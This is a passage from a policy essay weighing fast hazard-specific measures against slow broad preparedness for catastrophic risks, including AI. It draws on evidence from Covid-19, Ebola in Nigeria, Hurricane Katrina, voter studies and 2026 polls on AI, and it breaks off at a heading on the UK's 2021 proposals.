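The quick measure and the slow reform are almost equal if the risk is steady, but the quick measure is much better if the risk peaks early, even though it is half as strong. The calculations slightly overstate the slow reform's value, because its effect in year 15 matters only if civilisation survives until then.

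Both general and risk-specific measures can be fast or slow, so this is not simply an argument for risk-specific ones. A government could buy respirators in months, but improving the ventilation of every school and office would take many years. Bengio and colleagues report that companies could make some improvements to the security of AI models relatively quickly, while securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. An audit unit could open within months but achieve little until other departments had closed the gaps it found.

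An advocate who shares Christiano's view should therefore consider how soon a measure would take effect before considering how broad it is. Slow reforms would still have some value, because the danger would not end after three years. If people are still in charge by then, they will live with widely available AI that is far more capable than today's, and with whatever pathogens it can help someone make. Better institutions and cleaner indoor air would be useful for as long as these dangers lasted.

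If the peak comes ten years later, as in the last row of the table, the slow reform removes about three times as much risk as it does with an early peak. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, and the AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues are wary of slowing AI as an end in itself, but they accept that it can provide valuable time. Slowing AI is a risk-specific request, but a successful campaign for it would also make broad reforms more valuable by delaying the peak.

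## Evidence from past crises

Delaying a danger helps only if governments use the extra time to prepare in ways that work when the crisis comes. Past emergencies are the most direct evidence of which preparations work. But no government chose its preparations at random, so in each case something else could explain the result.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Before Covid-19, Britain had much of what advocates of broad measures ask for: a national risk assessment covering many hazards, a central secretariat for civil emergencies and a law on emergency planning. It also ran large exercises. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes one in which more than 950 people spent three days rehearsing for pandemic influenza, then the top risk on the national register. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' capacity to deal with infectious disease,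 ranked Britain second in the world.

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in her *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had been "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency".

Before Covid-19, British planners worked from two scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 750,000 people, a death estimate that officials raised to 820,000 in 2019. The other was a new disease other than influenza, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The 2014 assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), estimated that such a disease would kill at most 200 people in Britain. The 2017 public risk register put the figure at up to 100. Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 by June 2023.

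SARS was a misleading model because few people had it without symptoms, so health workers could find patients, trace their contacts and stop the outbreak. Officials knew this might not work for the next virus. In the 2019 assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they wrote that control "cannot be guaranteed and a wider outbreak is possible". But they never added a third scenario, in which a disease other than influenza became a pandemic.

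The simplest diagnosis is that Britain had a specific plan but, as Hallett writes, had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials thought they could adapt the 2011 influenza strategy to other respiratory diseases, and described it as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But the government virtually abandoned it in early 2020.

The strategy may have had a worse fault than its choice of virus. It assumed that nobody could contain a new virus, so it planned to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks and gave little attention to preventing them. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that this was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018 and had reasons to blame its doctrine, but he was probably right, because a severe influenza pandemic would have left ministers with much the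 same choice between accepting mass deaths and improvising a lockdown.

General capacity was also weak. Health and social care ran close to their limits in ordinary years, and high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made people more vulnerable. Spare hospital beds and a healthier population would have helped against almost any disease. But both would have been very expensive, and they belong to budgets that are already large.

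The clearest gap was a system that could quickly expand testing, contact tracing and isolation. The health service had such routines for rare, dangerous infections, but they were small in scale and separate from pandemic planning. Such a system helps against many pathogens but not against floods, so it is a measure against a class of hazards. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the inquiry that nobody could keep a detailed response ready for every eventuality, but that "there are generic capabilities which are important across the piece".

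Britain therefore failed mostly at specific planning, with too narrow a target and too little attention to prevention. But the country's all-hazards system didn't catch these flaws, which is a difficulty for advocates of broad measures. Vallance's predecessor, Mark Walport, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments were not using the risk assessment consistently to decide on prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014 and felt he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergencies secretariat from 2016, said it didn't have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. The secretariat commissioned its first external review of the risk assessment only in January 2021.

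This history partly supports the case for the hypothetical audit unit. Officials had largely been checking their own work, and Hallett recommends an independent statutory body on preparedness. But Walport found part of the gap years in advance and could not get it closed, so an auditor with no power to make departments respond might have done no better.

Hallett's Covid-19 inquiry is good evidence of what British officials knew and decided, because it had legal powers, examined more than 18,000 relevant documents and heard 68 witnesses. It is much weaker evidence of how many lives better preparation would have saved, because it studied one country in hindsight and many of its witnesses had reputations to defend. Hallett also agreed with her expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on this scale.

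### Preparedness scores and Covid deaths

Comparisons between countries can test whether better-prepared countries had fewer deaths. Most use the Global Health Security Index, which gives 195 countries a score out of 100. Its six categories are prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes effective government, infrastructure and social inequality. The index mostly measures preparation for infectious disease, so these studies provide little evidence about all-hazards planning. The risk environment category comes closest to measuring general resilience.

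The first results cast doubt on the index. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that countries with higher scores had somewhat more COVID-19 deaths per million. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found the same early pattern in Europe, but it had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021. Much of the early pattern seems to have been an artefact, because countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations and record deaths more completely. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the pattern to misclassified deaths, age and the earlier arrival of the virus.

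Later studies corrected for such differences, but their results still conflicted. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, income and population density, and death rates among infected people for age, weight and other factors. None of its 12 preparedness measures had a meaningful link with either rate.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. To adjust for age structure, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if Covid-19 had killed people of each age at the American rate. With national income held constant, countries that scored 5 points higher on the index had a ratio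 0.21 lower, or about 12 per cent of the global average of 1.79.

The table compares the main studies. Correlations (*r*) range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

| Study | Countries and period | Corrections | Link between higher scores and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide, to July 2020 | None in the figure given | More deaths (*r* = 0.31) |
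| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK, to July 2021 | None in the figures given | More deaths early on (*r* = 0.52), fewer by July 2021 (*r* = −0.55) |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177, January 2020 to September 2021 | Under-reporting, age, income, season and others | None |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183, 2020 and 2021 | Under-reporting, age, income | Fewer deaths (ratio lower by 0.21 per 5 points) |

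The favourable result depends heavily on whose estimate of excess deaths is right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. The sources differ most for countries with low scores, where the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sources rely too much on reported deaths and so miss many deaths in badly prepared countries.

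That explanation is plausible, since one survey in Zambia found about ten times as many Covid deaths as the official count. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* also supports it. Its analysis of reported cases showed no benefit from preparedness, but after correction for incomplete reporting, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections in the first 100 days. However, all the estimates for countries without good records come from statistical models, and some of the researchers behind the favourable 2023 result work for organisations that help produce the index.

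Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only 59 countries with complete monthly death data to avoid the problem of missing records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. A high score may therefore mainly indicate that a country is rich and well run. The same doubt applies to a pre-Covid analysis by PHCC, a New Zealand public-health centre, which found that infectious diseases caused a smaller share of deaths in countries with higher scores. But splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect, and the sample leaves out most of the poorest countries.

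The separate categories are more informative than the total. In the 183-country study, risk environment had the strongest association with excess deaths, and was the only category whose association held under all three estimates of those deaths. In the 59-country study, only risk environment and early detection were significant in 2021. Among the indicators closest to what an audit unit would check, Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between deaths and either exercises or emergency operations after adjusting for income, and only a small link for emergency planning. The United States had the highest score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower death ratio.

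These results give some support to general resilience, but mostly to forms such as effective government, which no minister can adopt as a policy and advocates can't usefully ask for. Advocates can ask for exercise programmes, and the results don't show that exercises are useless, because the index records only whether a country holds them, not whether anyone acts on what they reveal.

### Trust

Bollyky and colleagues found a much clearer pattern for trust. Infection rates were lower where more people said that most others can be trusted, and where people had more confidence in their government. Denmark is at about the 75th percentile for both. If the associations were causal and every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, there would have been 12.9 per cent fewer infections worldwide. For trust between people, the reduction would have been 40.3 per cent (uncertainty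 range 24 to 51 per cent). Trust was not associated with the share of infected people who died, which fits the idea that trust reduces infections by making people more willing to follow advice.

Low trust between people is closely correlated with income inequality and corruption, and the researchers tested each factor separately, so they can't tell which of them caused the differences in infection rates. Some countries had no survey data on trust. The background factors in the main model left about 60 per cent of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

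Findings from other studies are mixed. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports lower mortality where social trust was higher, but *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* describes a comparison in which infections peaked early in countries with either very low or very high trust. People who trust one another may mix more freely, which spreads a virus before anyone has issued advice about it.

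Even if the whole effect is causal, it is difficult to ask governments to raise trust. In the earlier formula, *r* could be large, but *a* × *d* is probably very small because nobody knows how to raise a country's trust to Danish levels. Bollyky and colleagues make the more modest recommendation to invest in risk communication and work with communities. They point to the West African Ebola epidemic, when Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households and look for patients.

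### Polio workers against Ebola

On 20 July 2014, a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. Nigeria had no national Ebola programme on the scale of its polio campaign, which had a command centre, experienced field staff and a network of people who looked for cases of paralysis.

*The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola Virus* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes how Nigeria's government redirected its polio programme to fight Ebola. Officers from the programme's emergency operations centre reached Lagos on 23 July 2014, the day doctors diagnosed the first case, and the centre's deputy manager took charge of the response. Polio surveillance staff traced contacts and recorded them on mobile phones, using a method the programme had developed to follow its vaccination teams. They followed 892 contacts and lost track of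 only one. Nigeria had 20 confirmed or probable cases and eight deaths, and the outbreak was over in 93 days. The wider epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

Nigeria's polio programme gave it people who knew how to find cases, a chain of command and a way of handling data, all of which it could use against Ebola even though the polio vaccine was no use there. *The role of polio emergency operations centers* reports that Nigeria used the programme's emergency operations centres and staff in other outbreaks up to 2019. A campaign against one hazard can therefore leave behind some of the capacity that advocates of broad measures want. Such a campaign may also be easier to fund than broad measures, because donors can see what it is for.

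However, this evidence comes from a single case, described mostly by people who worked for the World Health Organization, a partner in the polio programme. It can't show how Nigeria would have handled Ebola without polio workers. The response also needed money, laboratories, treatment centres and dozens of vehicles, and Vaz and his co-authors warn that the cost would make it hard to repeat elsewhere. According to *Poliomyelitis in Nigeria*, the polio programme also drew staff away from other work in a weak and understaffed health system. The same money might have produced a better outbreak service if the government had designed one for many diseases from the start.

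### Coronavirus research before 2020

The Covid-19 vaccines developed in 2020 are a second case of spillover, this time of knowledge from research on an earlier coronavirus. A coronavirus uses its spike protein to enter cells, and the protein changes shape in the process. Antibodies work best against the shape it has beforehand. Researchers studying MERS, a coronavirus first identified in 2012, found that two small changes to the protein would hold it in that shape, and published the method in 2017. Moderna and Pfizer used this method in their Covid-19 vaccines. Oxford's vaccine group had already tested a MERS vaccine in people, and it used the same carrier for the new virus's spike protein. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome.

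The success of the Covid-19 vaccines needed both a broad technology and specific knowledge. Scientists can adapt messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, to many viruses, but they have to know which protein to choose and how to stabilise it. They knew this for Covid-19 because two related viruses had already caused alarming outbreaks. Decades of well-funded work on HIV have not produced a vaccine, so a flexible technology alone isn't enough.

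Funding for the specific work was also unreliable. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, told Congress in March 2020 that his group had manufactured a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find the money to test it in people, because interest in coronaviruses had faded. Governments that fund research only against the current hazard will tend to stop too early. Research on whole families of viruses is a reasonable compromise, although nobody knows how much time it would save against a virus from an unstudied family.

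### American emergency management after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States reorganised its emergency system around terrorism. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had dealt mostly with natural disasters, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. Twelve of the department's 15 national planning scenarios were terrorist attacks. In July 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for emergency services went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. It also noted that terrorist attacks and natural disasters require mostly the same capabilities.

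Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast the following month and killed more than 1,300 people. Thousands waited for days in New Orleans without enough food or water. There is some evidence that preparing for terrorism had weakened preparation for other disasters. A Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), found that FEMA's relations with state and local officials had deteriorated, partly because the department had moved some of FEMA's grant programmes elsewhere.

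The same committee found that FEMA had never been able to handle a catastrophe the size of Hurricane Katrina, even before it joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. The Coast Guard, which joined the department at the same time, rescued more than 33,000 people. Weak leadership and mistakes by state and city officials also slowed the response. A single storm doesn't provide enough evidence to tell how much each cause contributed.

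Katrina is also mixed evidence for all-hazards planning. Most of New Orleans flooded because of failures in its levees and floodwalls, which were built to protect against a specific, well-known hazard. Officials had rehearsed for a similar hurricane in 2004, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, but had not finished the follow-up plans. Better emergency management would have sped up rescues, but far fewer people would have needed rescue if the floodwalls had been stronger.

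Congress responded in 2006 by giving FEMA more independence and returning much of its responsibility for preparedness. The argument about all-hazards planning has continued, and a presidential order of March 2025 called for moving away from such planning. The firmest lesson from Katrina is that a campaign on one specific risk can succeed too well and take over the staff, money and attention that other hazards need. Supporters of such campaigns rarely mention this danger, which Folke and colleagues describe for specified resilience.

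### Survivable crises

All of these crises were survivable. Covid-19 caused about 22 million excess deaths, or roughly 0.3 per cent of humanity. The forecasting tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe at a tenth of humanity, about 36 times as many deaths. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the British inquiry that on the scale of potential pandemics, Covid-19 was "possibly quite far from the top". It killed about 1 per cent or less of the people it infected, compared with roughly 10 per cent for SARS and 35 per cent for MERS early in their outbreaks.

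The evidence applies best to the early stages of a catastrophe. Tracing the contacts of 20 people in Nigeria is much the same job whether the disease could kill thousands or billions, and a government that overlooks a scenario will be unprepared for it at any scale. But contact tracing worked against Ebola partly because people rarely spread it before they have symptoms, and an engineered pathogen might spread sooner.

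These cases provide almost no evidence about the last layer of defence, survival and recovery after a global catastrophe. In each, help came from places that were still functioning. Other states sent rescuers to New Orleans, international agencies sent specialists to Lagos, and during Covid-19 the factories, farms and power stations mostly kept running while scientists developed vaccines. A catastrophe that threatened extinction would leave few or no such places. The past also offers no case of an adversary like a hostile AI system.

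## Evidence on voters and political attention

A government is more likely to adopt either kind of measure if politicians expect to gain votes from it, or at least not to lose any. Campaigners often assume that a named threat such as AI wins political attention while general preparedness does not. That assumption concerns *a* in the earlier formula, the difference that advocacy makes to the chance of adoption. Political scientists have tested parts of this assumption with election results, polls and experiments, but mostly for floods and storms.

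### Votes for relief and for preparedness

The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. For each county, they collected data on the vote share of the president's party, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes. In an average year, the government spent $3.05 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

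Their method compares each county with itself at other elections, so places that always flood or always vote Republican don't distort the result. It also removes nationwide swings. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly below zero, and precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief.

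Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two presidential terms led to about 0.105 per cent less damage in the next term. That is $6.7 million of spending and $49.4 million of damage, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one term. Flood defences keep working in later terms, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than earlier ones. Allowing for both, each term's saving is worth about a third less than the one before, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar. The statistical margin of error on that total runs from about $3 to $27.

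Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve disaster response, such as training and contingency planning, and found no sign that it reduced damage. This is less encouraging for advocates of broad measures, but they counted only damage to property and crops, and better emergency response may mainly save lives.

The election results may also depend less on when the government spends money than on who receives it. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Relief for a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did, and individuals received only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending. Much of the preparedness spending was for specific, familiar hazards such as floods, and voters did not reward that either. The study therefore gives no reason to think that a DNA-screening law would win more votes than an audit unit, because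 neither pays individuals directly.

### Whether voters really dislike preparedness

Research elsewhere mostly confirms that relief wins votes. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) reviews this research and cites a study of droughts in Brazil in which voters rewarded the president's party for both relief and preparedness spending, though the effect of relief was larger and more reliable.

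Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results can't show what voters want if voters don't know what the government has done. In 2021 they asked 2,932 American adults whether the government should put disaster prevention, which they defined to include preparedness, or disaster relief first. Prevention was the choice of 69 per cent, and relief of 20 per cent. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

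Each person then rated four versions of a governor seeking re-election, who either had or hadn't raised spending on prevention or on relief. The governors who spent more had also raised taxes and cut other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. It increased the share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

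People answering a survey may give the answer that sounds responsible, so the researchers also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put forward at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of legislatures' referendums on all subjects. The sample is so small that if one of the approved measures had failed, the rate would have been below average. Most of the approved measures were also specific, such as $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey, although Pennsylvania's voters approved $100 million to improve emergency services in general.

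Hartmann's own experiment suggests why the elections and the surveys disagree. In southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, interviewers showed people pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates whose actions before and after a flood, and the success of those actions, varied at random. People gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but valued the two about equally when they knew both had succeeded. They seem to doubt that preparedness will work, which is reasonable when the evidence that it worked is a disaster that did less harm than it might have.

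In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, voters can't tell whether a politician is spending on prevention because the danger is real or because he can profit from the contracts. Fully rational voters may then knowingly re-elect politicians who spend too little.

Politicians may also misjudge voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research finding that American state legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparedness. In the same research, members of the public who were told what their state was spending wanted, on average, about six times as much for both preparedness and relief, according to Gilens and colleagues.

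The surveys and the election results are compatible if voters like preparedness but rarely hear about it. The governor experiment made prevention and relief equally visible, whereas in real elections voters see television coverage of rescues but not of drainage work. Healy and Malhotra's result is good evidence that governments get little credit for preparing, but weak evidence that voters would punish them for it.

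### Policy windows and focusing events

Disasters can briefly give preparedness the attention it usually lacks. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government to explain why some proposals suddenly become law. He described three streams that usually run separately: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and changes in the national mood. A policy window opens when advocates can join all three. It may close because journalists turn to other subjects, because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or because nobody has a workable proposal.

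In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how focusing events can open windows for policy change. He defined these as sudden, uncommon and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes tended to produce more discussion of how to prevent future harm, because engineers and seismologists had formed an organised group with proposals ready. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

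Ordinary disasters rarely lead to more preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties with more damage received more relief but not significantly more preparedness spending. Only exceptional events seem to change this. Healy and Malhotra describe how California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina. Experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after New Orleans flooded.

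Voters' attention to a disaster risk can fade within two years. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, and some repairs had been made in between, so the real loss of interest was probably smaller. Support for spending lasts longer than attention. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, after interest in Covid-19 had faded, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale.

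Political attention often fades long before a project is finished. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's defences, planning to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit in 2005. A reform that Congress can complete with a single vote is less exposed to this problem than one that needs money every year for decades.

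Both narrow and broad reforms have passed while a disaster held political attention. Congress created a federal system of airport security about ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed a law on oil spills about 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, ending a years-long dispute. The broad reform of emergency management after Hurricane Katrina took 13 months, and according to Healy and Malhotra it came with $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. These few cases suggest that narrow reforms can pass faster and that large sums tend to go to the hazard that has just struck. They can't establish how often each kind of reform succeeds, because people mostly remember the disasters that led to a law.

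Healy and Malhotra's data show the shift towards terrorism after 2001. Federal preparedness spending on natural disasters, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. With the firefighting grants included, most of which were related to terrorism, spending rose to $3.55.

Kingdon's work suggests a way to combine the two approaches. An advocate of an audit unit could draft the law in advance and present it after a laboratory accident or a large blackout, as a remedy for a failure the public has just seen. The strategy works only if a frightening but survivable catastrophe happens first.

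### Polls about AI and about preparedness

By autumn 2026, AI was the clearest example of a named threat that had won public attention. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults by the research centre AP-NORC, conducted on 24–28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI in the country was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

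Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" (38 per cent very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat). The question is easy to agree with, since someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The poll also came soon after warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure. Still, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

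Concern of this kind is weak evidence of how people will vote, because a person can be concerned about many things at once and an election forces a choice. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), on the midterm elections of 3 November, reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI, immigration and health care. The polling company Gallup (2026) avoids suggesting an answer by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Questions like this are a better guide to salience than a question about AI in a poll about AI.

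Voters who do put AI first also need to see a difference between the parties on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. When voters can't see a difference, their concern gives neither party much reason to act before an election. Public concern may still help an advocate in private, because a minister can support a safety rule knowing that most people would approve.

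General preparedness also polls well. The main questions in the survey by Gilens and colleagues named no particular hazard, and support for more spending on disasters was about as high as for roads and bridges and only slightly lower than for health. Their 2023 survey comes closest to directly testing broad against specific wording. It asked some people about "natural disasters", some about "public health disasters" and some about both, and support for prevention spending was almost the same in the first two groups.

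General preparedness seems popular partly because people think of familiar emergencies. When the researchers asked what came to mind about disaster spending, 47 per cent mentioned natural disasters and 44 per cent public health disasters. Support for preparing against floods and epidemics may not extend to hazards that nobody has experienced, let alone to an office that audits other departments' plans.

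### Messages about extinction

Some experiments test whether talk of extinction changes people's minds, but few measure support for a policy. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that the step from 80 per cent to extinction was worse than the step from peace to 80 per cent. About three-quarters thought so when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. Most people thus want to prevent extinction, but mainly because people would die, as in any disaster. An advocate therefore loses little by talking about a terrible pandemic instead of the end of humanity.

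*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms such as bias, and participants remained more worried about the immediate harms. This is evidence against the fear that one concern crowds out another, but the experiments measured concern shortly after people read a headline, whereas voters hear competing messages for months.

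Two other experiments dealt more directly with policy. In January 2023, Paul Ingram of CSER surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States about an imagined nuclear attack in Ukraine. Some first saw graphics about nuclear winter. Among Americans, support for nuclear retaliation was 16 per cent lower in the group that saw the graphics than in the group that didn't. Among Britons, it was 13 per cent lower. That is a large effect, perhaps because most people knew little about nuclear winter beforehand.

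Messages have much smaller effects on a subject that people have heard about for decades. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policy the most, but only by 2.6 per cent. A gloomy message increased willingness to share information the most, by 12.1 per cent, but none of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Frightening messages may therefore be better at spreading attention than at building support.

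None of these four experiments compared an appeal for general preparedness with an appeal about one hazard, which is the comparison advocates need. They do suggest that a message has the most effect when its information is new to people, and that this advantage fades as a threat becomes familiar.

### When low salience helps

Public attention can also make a measure harder to pass, because companies with money at stake organise and parties look for ways to differ from each other. In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched a network of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose AI rules they considered too restrictive. An audit unit is unlikely to attract opposition on that scale.

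Partisan division over AI has grown along with attention. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Majorities in both parties still think AI is developing too fast (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll), so the parties differ more in the strength of their concern than in its direction. Attention may not have caused the division, since Republicans may be following a president who favours rapid development.

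Better evidence for a causal link comes from Congress. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), the political scientist Frances Lee examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. The parties divided more sharply when the president had taken up an issue, even on subjects with little ideological content, such as space exploration. Senators in the other party had a reason to deny the president a success, whatever they thought of the proposal. An advocate who persuades a president to champion a reform may therefore lose the other party's votes for it.

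The survey by Gilens and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Republicans, Trump voters and other sceptical groups supported preventing pandemics less than preventing disasters in general. Covid-19 had made pandemics a partisan subject in the United States, and a general request had an advantage with these groups because it did not mention pandemics.

In *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021), Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued that Congress still passes a good deal of bipartisan legislation when few people are watching. Their examples are real, but an issue may get little attention because nobody objects to it, in which case keeping a controversial measure quiet would not make it pass. Low public attention also favours groups that are already organised. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of rules on company takeovers in Europe and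 Japan, found that managers usually got what they wanted when the public paid little attention, and often lost when it began to care. Low attention would therefore help an audit unit, which has no organised opponents, more than a strict law on frontier AI, which has wealthy ones. A DNA-screening law falls in between, since much of the industry supports binding rules.

Even programmes that sound as technical as hazard-mitigation grants do not always escape partisan conflict. An article published by the Office of Rep. Neguse (2026), a Democratic congressman from Colorado, says that FEMA sharply cut its grants for reducing disaster damage from July 2025. California was waiting for $1.68 billion, some of it for wildfire projects in counties that Donald Trump had won. Neguse has an interest in blaming the administration. Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says in a Georgia Tech press release on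 their work, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), that spending on prevention is unlikely to provoke a backlash if it is bipartisan, not wasteful and well explained. Advocates cannot always control whether it is bipartisan.

A programme that attracts little attention is also easy to end. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave communities $500,000 or $1 million each to work with local businesses on disaster preparation. Participants valued it, and the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to them in counties with the project than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive evidence that voters noticed, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle, where the project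 had helped to limit the damage.

Low public attention may therefore raise *a* in the earlier formula while lowering *d*, the chance that a measure lasts. FEMA released $1.1 billion in mitigation grants in 2026 after legal challenges. This was possible because states and towns knew what they were owed. An audit unit would have no such claimants, and few people outside government would notice if it closed.

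## What the United Kingdom did with both kinds of proposal

The audit unit and the DNA law both have real counterparts in Britain. In June 2021 a group of researchers asked the government in one document for independent audits of its plans for extreme risks and for screening of all DNA orders. Because both requests came from the same people, any difference in what followed probably has little to do with the campaigners' skill or reputation. But Covid-19 affected the two requests unequally, since a pandemic makes ministers more willing to spend money on disease than on risk in general.

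### The requests of 2021

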